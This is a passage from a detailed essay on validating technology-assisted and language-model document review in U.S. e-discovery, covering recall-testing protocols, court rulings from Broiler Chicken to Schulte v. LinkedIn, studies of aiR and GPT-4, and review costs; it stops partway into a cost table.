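Ahmadia and colleagues also want a blind first pass, but they would add a second in which the experts see the original decisions and reconsider every document on which they disagreed. The producing party would log the changes. The second pass lets experts correct their own mistakes, but because they reconsider only these disagreements, every change they make raises the review's measured accuracy. They never recheck documents that they and the review both got wrong. The appeals at TREC favored the assisted teams in the same way. A requesting party that accepts a second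 pass should ask for the scores from both passes.

Blind judging also doesn't make the expert neutral, because the producing party chooses and pays the expert. If the expert helped write the instructions for the original reviewers, they would probably repeat any narrow reading of the request.

### Losses at each stage

Many parties run a keyword search first, apply TAR to the documents it returns, and then have people read what the software ranks highly. Each stage loses some responsive documents, and later stages cannot recover them. Grossman and Cormack give an example in which keywords find 70% of the responsive documents, the software finds 80% of those, and reviewers correctly mark 75% of what reaches them:

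70% × 80% × 75% = 42%

The multiplication is exact only if each percentage is the share of responsive documents reaching a stage that also pass it. Lawyers often measure only one stage. In this example, a party that tested only the software could report 80% recall, almost twice the true figure for the production.

Biomet, a hip implant manufacturer, had searched by keyword before it used predictive coding, and its opponents wanted it to redo the search. The judge concluded that Biomet had missed a comparatively modest number of documents. Grossman and Cormack point out in their 2020 chapter that the keyword search alone had an estimated recall of about 60%, so the recall of the whole process must have been well below that.

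They advise parties to skip the keyword search where they can, because it mainly served to reduce how much people had to read, and the software now does that. If each of the three stages had 85% recall, dropping the keywords would raise overall recall from 61% to 72%. Some parties still need keywords to export documents from a cloud service or to limit fees when their vendor charges for every document it loads.

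### The *Broiler Chicken* protocol

In January 2018 a court adopted a protocol that dealt with most of these problems, in an antitrust case over the price of chicken. Grossman wrote it as special master, and it appears in Gilbert (2018), in *Order Regarding Search Methodology for Electronically Stored Information*. When a producing party believes it has found substantially all the responsive documents, it must do the following:

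1. Draw 500 random documents from those its reviewers marked responsive, 500 from those they marked non-responsive, and 2,000 from those the software excluded.
2. Mix the 3,000 documents together and have a lawyer who knows the case judge them blind.
3. Estimate the number of responsive documents in each group, and calculate recall from all three.
4. Give the requesting party and the special master the recall estimate, a table of the expert's decision on every sampled document, and a copy of each responsive document that the review had missed, unless it is privileged.

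The two sides then discuss whether the review is substantially complete. If they can't agree, the special master decides, and either side can go to the judge. If the excluded groups still contain a substantial number of responsive documents that matter and add to what the other side already has, the reviewing party must continue its review and may have to repeat the test.

Under the order, a recall estimate of about 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review, but a review can pass with a lower score if the missed documents are trivial, or fail with a higher one if they are important. The requesting party therefore receives the missed documents and can check whether they include the kind of smoking gun that Peck worried about in 2012.

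The protocol has two large gaps. The requesting party does not receive the sampled documents that the expert marked non-responsive, so it cannot check whether the expert read its requests too narrowly. The test also starts with the documents left after any keyword search, on the assumption that they are an adequate collection. If keywords had found 70% of the responsive documents, a score of 75% would mean an overall recall of about 53%.

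Gilbert partly dealt with the second gap by letting requesting parties ask for a limited number of employees' email to go to the software without a keyword search first. The model protocol in Grossman and Cormack's 2020 chapter goes further by adding a sample of 1,600 documents from those the keywords excluded, while reducing the original samples to 400, 400 and 1,600. The extra sample would reveal a disastrous keyword search, but if it contained no responsive documents, it would set only a rough upper limit on the number missed.

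### A production that was five-sixths irrelevant

A review with very high recall can also hurt the requesting party. Airline passengers accused the largest U.S. airlines of conspiring to restrain trade, and by April 2018 three of the airlines had handed over about 6 million documents, including more than 3.5 million from United. The passengers found that only about 600,000 of United's documents, or 17%, were responsive, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's opinion in *In re Domestic Airline Travel Antitrust Litigation* (2018).

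Just before it produced the documents, United reported 85% recall and 58% precision on its control set. A separate sample that United took from the production implied 97% recall and 17% precision. The passengers noticed the difference, and after several exchanges United acknowledged in late July that it had misreported its figures. At 58% precision, a production with 600,000 responsive documents would have contained about 1 million documents, less than a third of the number United produced.

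Judged by recall, United had met its duty to search very well, but the passengers had to do much of the sorting. Delta argued that their 70 lawyers should each be able to review three documents a minute, or 180 an hour, well above RAND's upper figure of 100. At a more ordinary 55 an hour, 70 lawyers would need about nine months of full-time work to review 6 million documents.

The judge extended the discovery deadlines by six months. CloudNine's *Plaintiffs Granted Discovery Extension Due to Defendant’s TAR Review Glitch* quotes her finding that the production varied greatly from the control set in recall and precision. If a target covers only recall, the producing party can easily reach it by lowering the cut-off score and sending more documents. Human review normally prevents this, because reviewers remove the unresponsive documents and the producing party pays for their time. The case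 also shows why the final test should use the documents the party actually hands over, since the problem appeared in the sample from United's production but not in the control set.

### *Uber* and *Insulin Pricing*

Passengers who say that drivers sexually assaulted them are suing Uber in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In March 2024, the court's *Pretrial Order No. 9* resolved the first disputes about Uber's searches. Uber had agreed to disclose recall and richness, but the parties disagreed about whether it must also disclose the underlying numbers. According to Ahmadia and colleagues, the court required Uber to disclose both measures but set no minimum for either.

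Uber then proposed to validate its review with a sample from the discard pile alone. In May 2024 the court rejected this and required samples of 500, 500 and 2,000 documents from the same three groups as in *Broiler Chicken*.

A New Jersey court reached the same result in April 2025, in litigation over insulin prices, when Judge Singh ordered the producing party to follow the *Broiler Chicken* protocol. She was reluctant to impose one side's validation method on the other, and she accepted that the producing party normally knows best how to search its own files. But the party still had to persuade her that its test was reasonable, and it had not done so on what she called a limited record. She feared that its plan would lead to "opaque and potentially unreliable recall calculations".

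Forrest advised the plaintiffs in both cases. ACEDS presents the two rulings as a rejection of elusion-only validation, but they are narrower than that. Each came from one trial court on the arguments before it, and Singh left room for a party with better evidence to defend a different method. Still, the burden had shifted considerably since *Hyles* in 2016, when Peck left it to the plaintiff to show deficiencies. Singh required the producing party to justify its test before anyone had found a gap in its production.

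In June 2025 Uber was on the other side of the same argument, wanting to check the decisions of lawyers for some of the passengers, who had to produce material from their social media accounts. *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases* (Favro, 2026) reports that the court let Uber review samples of this material, learn which items the lawyers had marked responsive, and negotiate over those in dispute. The court acknowledged that producing parties traditionally decide what is responsive, but made an exception because the responsiveness of social media posts can be subjective. The studies of reviewer agreement suggest that the same is true of ordinary email.

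A year later, in a separate case, the Federal Trade Commission wanted Uber to raise its TAR recall target from 75% to 85% and to hand over a random sample of the training documents it had marked non-responsive, according to eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample* (2026). Judge Hixson refused the request for a higher target because Uber's deadline was only 11 days away. He thought the request for a sample had merit, noting that parties sometimes exchange training sets so that each can see what the other is calling responsive.

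The second request was probably more useful. A ten-point difference in recall is smaller than the margin of error in many validation samples, but a few hundred rejected documents can show whether the two sides agree on what the discovery request covers.

### The producing parties' case

Producing parties have serious arguments against all this, the most basic of which is cost. At 55 documents an hour, an expert needs about 55 hours to judge 3,000 documents, which costs about $11,000 at $200 an hour and $55,000 at $1,000 an hour. That is small compared with the cost of having people read a million documents at roughly $1.27 each. But if they read only 20,000, the review costs about $25,000, and the test could cost more. Gilbert's order allows a party to ask for smaller samples if 3,000 documents would be disproportionate. A party that fails the test also faces further review and perhaps a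 second test, possibly just before a deadline.

They also object to "discovery on discovery", meaning demands for information about how an opponent searched rather than about the facts of the case. Courts generally discourage it unless the requesting party first gives a specific reason to think the search was inadequate. Without such a limit, the parties could spend as long litigating the search as the dispute itself. Answering these demands can also reveal how a party's lawyers see the case. Ahmadia and colleagues advise parties to disclose their general method and overall results, but to consider claiming protection for their training decisions and their analysis of particular errors. A request for non-responsive documents asks for more than the rules require, since a party has to produce only relevant ones.

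Under the doctrine, the requesting party often needs the information to show that it needs the information. In *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt* (2018), the parties disputed whether Mallinckrodt should end its review by sampling the documents it had discarded, as the plaintiffs wanted, or whether the plaintiffs should identify gaps in the production themselves. In the *Order Establishing Production Protocol for Electronically Stored Information*, the judge observed that the result of such a test is sometimes bad, so "parties and attorneys would rather not know". If the parties agree on a protocol before the review, the requesting party doesn't have to show a need for the test, because it takes place whether or not anyone suspects a failure.

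Forrest expects language models to give requesting parties more evidence of their own. A model could find months when an employee seems to have sent no email, or reports that a message mentions but the production lacks. Such gaps could supply the specific grounds that courts ask for, though ACEDS offers no test of how well this works.

The strongest argument for the producing parties is Landow's from 2012, that nobody tested purely human review. Ahmadia and colleagues say that people still rarely validate it. An elusion sample checks the new part of the process, the documents that software excluded without a person looking at them. Requesting parties used to accept reviewers' mistakes, so a company could reasonably ask why it should have to measure them only because it used better software.

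The *Broiler Chicken* protocol meets this objection by applying the same test to manual review. A party that uses no software draws 500 documents from those its reviewers accepted and 2,500 from those they rejected. This removes the penalty for using TAR, at least within a case that adopts the protocol. Testing both methods is also the only way to find out whether the software did worse than the people it replaced, rather than just whether it fell short of a target. But keyword searches that precede the review still go untested under the order, even though they may lose more responsive documents than any other stage.

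### What one score can certify

Grossman did as much as anyone to establish recall testing in court, but she and Cormack are also among its sharpest critics. In their 2021 article, they argue that researchers developed recall to compare search methods under identical conditions, which a single lawsuit cannot reproduce. They compare recall to the cure rate of an antibiotic, which doctors learn from trials on many patients. A doctor treating one patient chooses a drug that did well in trials and then watches for signs of recovery, which are encouraging but prove little.

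On this view, a validation sample can reveal a major failure but cannot guarantee success. It also does not show whether more review would find enough additional documents to justify its cost, which is the relevant question for proportionality. Two review teams might both reach 75% recall, but one could find most of the remaining documents in another week while the other would have to read half the collection.

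Their 2020 chapter gives a deliberately absurd example of a misleading score. A party takes an expert's decisions on the whole collection and relabels 30% of the responsive documents as non-responsive. Measured against the same expert's decisions, the result has 70% recall, which many lawyers would accept. A second, independent expert would agree with only about 70% of the first expert's decisions, so recall measured against the second expert is at most 49%. A score of 70% therefore means little unless the other side knows who set the standard and whether that person was independent of the review.

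A review can also score well while missing a whole category of documents. Grossman and Cormack suggest that perhaps 70% of the responsive documents in a typical case are similar to one another and only marginally important, while a minority are unlike the rest and very important. A review could miss that entire minority and still reach 70% recall. They recommend searching the rejected documents for specific things that ought to be there, much as an auditor checks suspicious transactions as well as random ones. In *Deal Genius v. O2Cool* (2023), applying one more search term to the discarded documents produced results that cast doubt on an elusion test.

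Grossman and Cormack would prefer courts to ask first whether a method has done well in independent tests, and then use a sample to check that nothing went badly wrong. Few vendors had submitted their products to such tests at the time. Courts therefore had little evidence except the score from the case before them, which may explain why judges kept adopting a protocol whose author warned against relying on that score.

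They also proposed a way to make that number easier to interpret. Two equally qualified experts would judge the same validation sample without seeing each other's decisions. The lawyers would use one expert's decisions as the standard and score both the review and the other expert against them. If the review did at least as well as the second expert, it would be about as good as having that expert read the whole collection, whatever its recall. This would replace an arbitrary target such as 75% with the comparison that had originally justified TAR. It would also double the cost of judging the sample, and in 2020 they knew of nobody who had tried it.

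## 2023 to 2026: language models become the reviewers

Predictive coding software needed thousands of decisions from lawyers because it could learn what a request covered only from examples. A large language model can instead work from a written description, as junior reviewers always have. Before a large review, senior lawyers write a protocol, from a few pages to several dozen, with the case background, the names of the important people and a definition of what is responsive. Since 2023, lawyers have given language models much the same text.

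### From examples to instructions

In *Beyond the Bar* (2024), Omrani, Yang and colleagues described the first system of this kind tested on a live lawsuit. They turned the protocol into a prompt, the instructions given to the model. They kept the definition of responsiveness and the lists of people and terms, but left out the sections on privilege, which a lawyer can easily ignore but which might make the model's output worse. For each document, the prompt asked for passages that might make it responsive, reasons for and against, and a score: 1 for not responsive, 2 for borderline, 3 for responsive and 4 for very responsive. Relativity's commercial tool, aiR for Review, uses nearly the same scale.

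A review with such a tool usually goes like this:

1. Lawyers draft a prompt from the review protocol.
2. They run it on a small sample and compare the results with human decisions on the same documents.
3. They look at each disagreement, decide which side was right, and reword the prompt where the model went wrong. They repeat this on fresh samples until the results are good enough.
4. They run the final prompt on the whole collection, often after a keyword search has reduced it.
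5. An expert reviewer judges a random sample, and the lawyers estimate recall and precision.

Lawyers reword the prompt instead of training the software. They have no seed documents to argue about, and they can change how the software applies a request by editing a sentence. But the model handles each document separately, and a reviewer's corrections don't affect it until somebody adds them to the prompt. aiR also gives each document one of a few possible scores instead of producing a full ranking. Lawyers who want higher recall therefore mostly have to choose whether to include the borderline documents, whereas older software lets them lower the cut-off by any amount.

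### The first results

Omrani and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on a lawsuit with 133,638 documents. Senior lawyers on the case set the standard by judging 547 sampled documents. GPT-4 had 96% recall and 60% precision, while the contract lawyers who did the first-pass review had 55% recall and 91% precision.

The recall figure is less impressive than it looks. The published counts imply that about 45% of the documents were responsive and that GPT-4 would have marked about 72% of the collection as responsive. Marking everything would have given 100% recall and 45% precision. The senior lawyers saw GPT-4's output and the contract lawyers' decisions before they judged, so the standard they set was not independent of either. All eleven authors worked for Relativity, which was developing the product, or for its partner in the study, Redgrave Data. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the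 study matters mainly because it came first.

Keeling, Mangum and colleagues, lawyers at Redgrave, tested aiR on a closed matter in which a company had answered a regulator's subpoena. The full study, *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, appeared in the Journal of Technology Law & Policy's conference issue, *13th Annual UF Law E-Discovery Conference* (2026). They ran their first prompt on 50 documents. The model and the original reviewers disagreed on six, and two lawyers who had managed the original review sided with the model on five. In a second batch of 50, the model and the reviewers disagreed on ten, and the lawyers sided with the model on four. Both times they found that the model gave too much weight to certain industry terms, so they added wording saying that those terms alone did not make a document responsive.

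They then ran the prompt on 1,600 emails and attachments, which took about 35 minutes. One person reading 55 documents an hour would need 29 hours. The two lawyers divided the 1,600 documents between them, judged every one, and found 559 responsive.

| | Marked responsive | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline documents left out | 554 | 83.9% | 84.7% |
| Borderline documents included | 922 | 96.2% | 58.4% |

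The 368 borderline documents made up nearly a quarter of the sample, and only 69 of them were responsive. An early excerpt from the article gave recall as 89% instead of 83.9%. The precision figures also depend on the share of responsive documents, which was 35% in the sample. If only 7% of a collection were responsive and the tool wrongly accepted unresponsive documents at the same rate, its precision without the borderline documents would be about 44%.

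The tool did worse when the answer was not in the text of a single document. One issue covered only the year 2023, and because the tool did not use the documents' dates, its precision on that issue was 18%. The lawyers gave up on a set of industry workpapers because the software had split the cover pages from the documents they described, and the extracted text did not show which boxes were ticked. The study used a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was about two years old when the article appeared. A newer model would probably do better on much of this, but no model can use a date or a tick that the software does not pass to it.

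### The Redgrave study

In June 2026 Robert Keeling and three colleagues at Redgrave published a harder test. It used 45,004 documents from the drug maker Mallinckrodt, which are part of a public archive on the opioid industry. Their paper, *Results Are In*, explains that a document counted as relevant only if it contained evidence that somebody had complied with, violated or recklessly disregarded federal rules on drug marketing and controlled substances, and not if it merely mentioned opioids or sales.

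Redgrave reviewed the collection twice. In the first, a managed review, 24 people read documents in the order active-learning software ranked them. They read 34,409 over seven business days and left 10,595 in the discard pile. In the second, a lawyer wrote prompts for aiR and ran it on the whole collection. An expert reviewer then judged a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing either review's results, and found 73 responsive. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

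| | Managed review | aiR |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 64% (52–75%) | 88% (78–94%) |
| Precision | 39% (30–48%) | 29% (23–35%) |
| Lawyers' time | 1,123 hours | 18 hours |

aiR found 64 of the 73 documents that this expert judged responsive, and the managed review found 47. The intervals for recall do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

The time saved is harder to judge. If the sample is representative, aiR marked about 10,100 documents as responsive, and the expert would have rejected about 7,200 of them. Keeling argues that marking more documents is often worth it, since one missed document can change a case. But reading 10,100 documents at 55 an hour takes more than 180 hours. The producing party spends that time if it checks the documents before handing them over, and otherwise its opponent does.

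### A test that could not find the mistakes

The managed review team tested its work in the usual way, by sampling the documents it had discarded, and the result implied that it had found 100% of the responsive documents. The expert sampled the whole collection and estimated that the team had found 64%.

In *Gen AI TAR*, Cameron attributes the gap to responsive documents that reviewers had read and wrongly rejected. A sample of the discard pile does not include these documents. The software also learns from each wrong rejection and may rank similar documents lower. If the same team later judges a sample of the pile, it will probably reject those similar documents too.

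Human reviewers accounted for nearly all the missed documents. The software's ranking had shown them about 71 of the 73 responsive documents, according to figures from Cormack and Grossman, and they accepted 47. They also accepted more than 70 documents that the expert rejected, so they were not simply stricter than he was. They read a difficult legal rule differently or applied it carelessly, but with only one expert, it is impossible to tell how much each contributed.

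### Corrected or persuaded

After the blind review, the expert went back to 151 documents that he had marked non-responsive and aiR had marked responsive. This time he saw the model's explanation and the passages it cited. He changed ten documents to responsive and six to borderline, and did not change the other 135.

Keeling concludes that the tool helped the expert find evidence he had overlooked. On this reading, the expert used the explanations as leads. He can hardly have deferred to them, since he kept his original answer about nine times out of ten.

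Cameron sees two possibilities. If the ten changes were corrections, the expert had originally missed at least 10 of 83 responsive documents, or 12%, about the same share that aiR missed by his standard. If they were not, the model's fluent explanations had swayed the expert who was supposed to be checking it. The experiment cannot show which happened, because no second expert judged the changes. The first expert also never saw the model's arguments against documents he had accepted, so he had no chance to change his mind the other way.

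There was also no control in which the expert reread the 151 documents without the explanations. Experts change some of their answers on a second reading, as the state archivist did in Cormack and Grossman's 2017 study, so some of the ten changes may have had nothing to do with the model.

All ten changes favoured aiR, whether or not they were correct. Counting them raises its recall from 88% to 89% and its precision from 29% to 33%. The second pass that Ahmadia and colleagues recommend for validation samples has the same bias when the expert reconsiders only the disagreements, and showing the expert a persuasive argument could increase that bias. Omrani and colleagues cite an experiment in which experts who did not know the source of the explanations preferred a language model's to another human expert's. Lawyers may therefore find a model's explanation convincing even when its decision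 is wrong.

Cameron proposes running the second look in both directions, with an independent expert to rule on the changes. He also points out that the study tested only yes-or-no decisions. The same kind of software writes summaries and chronologies of the evidence that lawyers already rely on, but there is no answer key for a chronology. Cameron credits Grossman with the observation that a citation can confirm that the model used the right document, but not that it interpreted it correctly.

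### The same data on equal terms

Redgrave shared its data with Cormack and Grossman, who published a reanalysis. They mainly objected that the study had compared two different tasks. Redgrave's managed review was filtered, meaning that a person checks each document the software picks and the party produces only those the person accepts. Its aiR review was unfiltered, meaning that the software's decision is final. The managed review therefore lost recall whenever a first-pass reviewer rejected a document that the expert considered responsive, but these rejections did not affect aiR's score.

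Cormack and Grossman calculated recall for both tools under both arrangements:

| | Unfiltered | Filtered by first-pass reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| aiR | 88% | 59.5% |
| Active learning | 97% | 64% |

Redgrave had compared the 88% with the 64%. When the same reviewers make the final decisions for both tools, aiR's lead disappears and the two perform about equally.

The 97% is also an unfair comparison, because it comes from counting all 34,409 documents that reached the reviewers as responsive. That is three-quarters of the collection, and precision would be about 9%. Cormack and Grossman accept that such a review would probably be disproportionate. They rely more on curves that plot how many responsive documents each method finds as it selects more documents. On those curves, aiR's results fall within the margin of error of the older methods.

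They then trained their own 2016 method, a scalable version of continuous active learning, on 2,000 of the first-pass reviewers' decisions and let it classify the remaining documents without human confirmation. Its recall and precision were about the same as aiR's, with or without the borderline documents. It could also reach any recall the lawyers chose, while aiR offered two settings and no principled way to choose between them. Converting the documents into numerical form took less than an hour, and training and classification then took eight seconds on ordinary hardware.

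The results differ slightly when measured by overlap with the expert's decisions. The overlap was 32% for the first-pass reviewers, 36% for the scalable method, and for aiR 28% with the borderline documents and 42% without them. The language model at its stricter setting therefore agreed with the expert most, though with 73 responsive documents the difference between 36% and 42% may well be chance. Professional reviewers seldom agree with one another much more than that, so neither method was far below the agreement a second person would have reached.

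The reanalysis weakens the claim that the language model classified documents better than the older software, but the managed review's production still lacked about a third of the documents that the expert considered responsive, after 1,123 hours of work. Redgrave's reviewers worked at about 30 to 40 documents an hour, so 2,000 decisions would have taken them 50 to 65 hours. The older method would have saved about 95% of the reviewers' time, against 98% for aiR. Most of the saving came from not having people read every document, and lawyers could have achieved that without a language model. The model's own advantage was that nobody had to label 2,000 documents first.

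Both sides had something to gain. Keeling published his account on Relativity's website, and Relativity's *Putting Gen AI to the Test* advertises the study with the promise of a 98% cut in review hours. Cimplifi, an e-discovery provider that helped with the study, described itself as neutral in *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026), but also called aiR a defensible alternative to older methods. The method that did so well in the reanalysis was Cormack and Grossman's own, and they had a commercial interest in it. To its credit, Redgrave gave its data to likely critics and, according to Cameron, resolved close calls against the AI.

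The study covers one case, one team of reviewers and one attempt at writing prompts. The 45,004 documents were not a random selection from Mallinckrodt's 1.4 million. The press has written about the opioid litigation for years, so a model's training data might include more about it than about an obscure commercial dispute. Redgrave has kept its prompts confidential, so outsiders cannot repeat the aiR half of the experiment. They also cannot compare the costs of the two methods, because Relativity declined to tell Cormack and Grossman how much usage a subscription includes or what it charges beyond that.

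### Agreeing on the rules in advance

*Guardrails Before Greenlights* (Winston & Strawn, 2026) reported that, as of January 2026, no legal authority supported calling a language model's responsiveness decisions reasonable. Ahmadia and colleagues argued that none was needed, because a language model is TAR with a new classification engine and lawyers can validate it the same way. Some litigants negotiated their own terms without waiting for a ruling.

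In *EEOC v. Tesla* (2025), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law and the carmaker submitted a proposed protocol to the court. TransPerfect Legal's *EEOC v. Tesla, Inc* (2025) reproduces the relevant clause. Tesla gave notice that it might use TAR or generative AI on the documents left after a keyword search. Before replacing lawyers' responsiveness review with such tools, a party would have to negotiate in good faith over the technology, the process and a statistically sound way to measure recall, and disclose enough for the other side to make informed choices in those negotiations. TransPerfect, which sells document review, thought this might be a tipping point. But the clause only required the parties to negotiate, and it set no recall target or validation method.

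The parties in *James v. Cerebras Systems* (2026), in federal court in Northern California, went much further. Their agreed protocol treats generative AI as a separate category, according to ACEDS's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026). A party that uses it must hand over its prompts, validation calculations and elusion rates. A party that plans to run a keyword search before the AI review must disclose this and compare the number of documents found with and without the keywords. The requesting party may sample the documents the keywords excluded.

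The prompts may be the most useful of these disclosures. With trained software, a party's interpretation of a request is spread over thousands of decisions on individual documents, many of which it has no duty to show anyone. A prompt contains the interpretation in a few pages, which an opponent can read and object to before the review starts. Producing parties are reluctant to disclose it for the same reason. Ahmadia and colleagues warn that a prompt can expose the legal analysis of the lawyers who wrote it, and they expect parties to claim protection for it. ACEDS reports that in disputes over other uses of AI, two courts protected litigants' prompts, while a third let the other side obtain an expert's prompts.

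### *Schulte v. LinkedIn*

About a week after *Cerebras*, another judge in the same court ruled on what happens when the parties have not agreed. LinkedIn Premium subscribers were suing the company for monopolization. On May 15, 2026, LinkedIn gave them 25 search strings and told them it would run aiR on the 204,444 documents the strings returned. When the subscribers asked for more information about this unfiltered review, LinkedIn disclosed that it had used no training set, that aiR would make the final decisions on responsiveness, and that people would check samples from each category.

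The plaintiffs asked the court to forbid the keyword search, make LinkedIn run aiR on the complete files of 19 employees, and make it disclose its elusion estimates, its error rate and the number of people checking the results. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused all three requests in an order signed on June 30.

She found that the plaintiffs had objected to the keyword search in general without showing that any of the 25 strings was too narrow. Two employees' files alone came to about 800 gigabytes, and loading everything would have meant paying to process, store and review several terabytes. She relied partly on the *Biomet* case, in which the court had accepted a similar keyword search. But she told the two sides to discuss the strings within 21 days and allowed the plaintiffs to return to court if they could not agree.

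Beeler gave two reasons for denying the request for metrics, and eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant's Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026) quotes both at length. First, the parties' existing order required them only to disclose whether they would use TAR to filter out documents. She classed aiR as "a form of Technology Assisted Review" and held that LinkedIn had done more than the order required. Second, she treated the request as discovery on discovery, which requires evidence of a specific deficiency in the production. The plaintiffs had pointed only to the number of documents in the review, and she held that a number alone did not prove a deficiency.

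Peck (2026), now retired from the bench and writing with a colleague at the law firm DLA Piper, calls *Schulte* the first federal decision to accept generative AI for final responsiveness decisions. "Accept" is somewhat strong, because, as Peck acknowledges, the plaintiffs never challenged that use of the model and Beeler never questioned it. Toal, Chepiga and Gotler (2026), in *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*, give her silence more weight and contrast it with the reassurance Peck thought lawyers needed in *Da Silva Moore*. Fourteen years after that decision, a court let software select which of 204,444 documents to produce without discussing whether the software was accurate enough.

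The law supports the refusal to order disclosure better than the evidence does. In Redgrave's managed review, a sample of the discard pile was misleading because it left out the documents that people had wrongly rejected. In an unfiltered review, the model makes every rejection, so the pile contains all its misses. LinkedIn's elusion rate, combined with a sample of the documents aiR accepted, would have given a fair estimate of recall for everything that survived the keyword search. LinkedIn was already having people check samples from each category, so if it drew them at random, it probably had most of the numbers it needed. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn’s Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* points out that only the producing party can make this calculation. Under Beeler's order, the opposing party must find a gap in the production before it can see the result.

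The judges in *Uber* and *Insulin Pricing* had been more demanding, but the parties there were arguing about which validation method to adopt. The LinkedIn plaintiffs were bound by an order that did not require disclosure of any validation. According to ACEDS, the parties had negotiated that order in 2023 and never tried to amend it. ACEDS advises lawyers who want an opponent's error rates to negotiate for them at the start of a case.

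LinkedIn's lawyers still had to certify under Rule 26(g) that they had made a reasonable inquiry. When nobody reads most of the documents, that certification depends on how carefully the lawyers wrote the prompt, tested it and sampled the results. *Schulte* does not require them to show any of this work to the other side, but a party will need it if evidence of a gap later emerges.

The order binds no other court, and ComplexDiscovery had found no further ruling on LinkedIn's search strings by early August. An English tribunal, the Competition Appeal Tribunal, had been more cautious in *Gormsen v. Meta* (December 2025), where it neither required nor prohibited AI-assisted review. It said the technology was not experimental or generally inappropriate when it supplements human review under rigorous checks, but questioned whether language models could handle such a complex case.

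## What happened to costs and to human reviewers, 2012 to 2026

RAND recommended predictive coding in 2012 because it doubted that lawyers could cut the cost of review by three-quarters while reading every document. It is hard to tell whether the software saved that much, because trade surveys show roughly how many lawyers used it but seldom measure costs. The best public evidence on cost comes from one lawsuit in which a judge went through the invoices.

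### How many lawyers used it

Horrigan (2016), a lawyer at Relativity, suggested that TAR was no longer a seldom-used novelty if more than 70% of legal teams were using it. In a survey that year by the International Legal Technology Association (ILTA), a similar share, 62% of 200 respondents, had used TAR on at least one case in the previous 12 months, but only 11% had used it on more than ten. In 2017, with 99 respondents, the shares were 70% and 15%. Vendors could truthfully quote the higher shares, but the lower ones are a better guide to how lawyers usually worked.

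Since 2021, Doug Austin, who edits the trade blog eDiscovery Today, has asked people in a yearly survey how often they use predictive coding. The table shows five of the six surveys.

| Survey | Respondents | Use it in all or most cases | Use it in very few or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 183 | 31.1% | 32.8% |
| 2022 | 281 | 25.9% | 36.3% |
| 2023 | About 410 | 29.2% | 35.4% |
| 2024 | 444 | 30.1% | 27.8% |
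| 2026 | 559 | 34.4% | 26.9% |

The first two rows come from an article by Austin, and the others from eDiscovery Today's *2023 State of the Industry Report Is Out!* (2023), *2024 State of the Industry Report Is Out!* (2024) and *2026 State of the Industry Report Is Out!* (2026). The first survey had 183 respondents, which would give a margin of error of about seven percentage points even in a random sample, so regular use may not have risen between 2021 and 2026. Respondents also chose to take part, and in 2026 more than a third of them worked for software or service providers. Austin expected the results to overstate use across the profession.

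The American Bar Association's 2022 survey supports that suspicion. Two-thirds of its respondents worked alone or in firms with fewer than 50 lawyers. Only 19.2% said they used predictive coding to process or review electronic documents, compared with 80.6% for search terms, and 73% were completely unfamiliar with predictive coding. Nelson (2012), in *ABA Survey Shows Rapid Rise in Predictive Coding*, reported that 23% of respondents to the association's 2012 survey had used it, up from 15% a year earlier, but warned that few people agreed on what the term meant. The survey questions changed, so the results do not prove a decline, but they give no sign that ordinary firms adopted the method in the decade after *Da Silva Moore*.

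Generative AI has spread faster, though few lawyers use it routinely. In Austin's 2026 survey, 17.7% of respondents used it in all or most of their cases, while 23.3% said it had already transformed discovery. Austin attributed the difference to hype. Fong (2026), in *A Reflection on eDiscovery Today's 2026 State of the Industry Report*, adds that 66.2% had applied it to document review in actual projects.

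### Why lawyers held back

Austin gives three reasons why lawyers avoided TAR: they didn't understand it, they didn't want to change how they worked, and opponents demanded more proof from them when they used it. The bar association's 73% figure supports the first reason. Austin points out that many lawyers also understand keyword search poorly but think they understand it.

The third reason fits the disputes over validation. Austin quotes Peck, who blamed opponents for discouraging TAR by demanding "extensive involvement in the process and overly complex verification". Requesting parties had good reason to ask for tests, but they rarely asked for the same tests of older methods. A cautious lawyer could therefore avoid the argument by choosing an older method, even though it was probably worse.

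Billing by the hour gave law firms a reason to keep reviewing documents manually. Austin says only that this may explain some cases, and the surveys do not measure it. In one of Austin's examples, a party expected to pay between $140,000 and $235,000 for 15 people to review 225,000 documents, apparently without considering TAR. This could reflect a wish to protect income, but also ignorance or habit.

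Many cases are also too small to justify technology-assisted review. Setting up the software, supervising it and judging a validation sample cost about the same for 20,000 documents as for 2 million. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas whom Fong quotes, observed that most lawsuits involve less money than the big cases that dominate discussions of electronic discovery.

### The bill in *Lawson*

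*Lawson v. Spirit Aerosystems, Inc.* (2020), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, shows what TAR cost when lawyers did use it. Larry Lawson had been chief executive of Spirit, which makes large aircraft parts such as fuselages. After retiring, he advised an investment firm that was trying to replace directors of Arconic, another aerospace supplier. Spirit said this broke his promise not to work for a competitor and stopped paying his retirement benefits. He sued for between $39 million and $53 million, and the two sides disputed whether Spirit and Arconic were in the same business.

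Lawson first wanted Spirit to search the files of 69 people, but the court let him choose only ten. He proposed 803 search terms, many of them words that an aircraft manufacturer uses all the time. An earlier list had included "Elliott", which was the investment firm's name but also the name of more than 60 current or former Spirit employees. The court then limited him to 25 terms, which returned about 322,000 documents, and a sample suggested that only 5% were responsive. Spirit had already spent about $139,000 on three rounds of sampling. It warned that TAR could cost hundreds of thousands more and would find little of value, but Lawson insisted on it.

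Spirit's vendor used continuous active learning. Seventeen contract lawyers, most billed at $55 an hour, did nearly all the first-pass review. They read 76,802 documents in 2,970.5 hours, about 26 an hour, for $172,343.50. Lawyers at two law firms then spent 650 hours, mainly checking the documents marked responsive. Spirit had planned to stop at 65% recall but continued to 85% after Lawson objected. The review produced 9,128 responsive documents and a larger number of unresponsive ones attached to them.

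The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas itemized Spirit's $791,700 request in its October 2020 order. The table groups the items and adds their shares of the total.

| Item | Amount claimed | Share |
|---|---|---|
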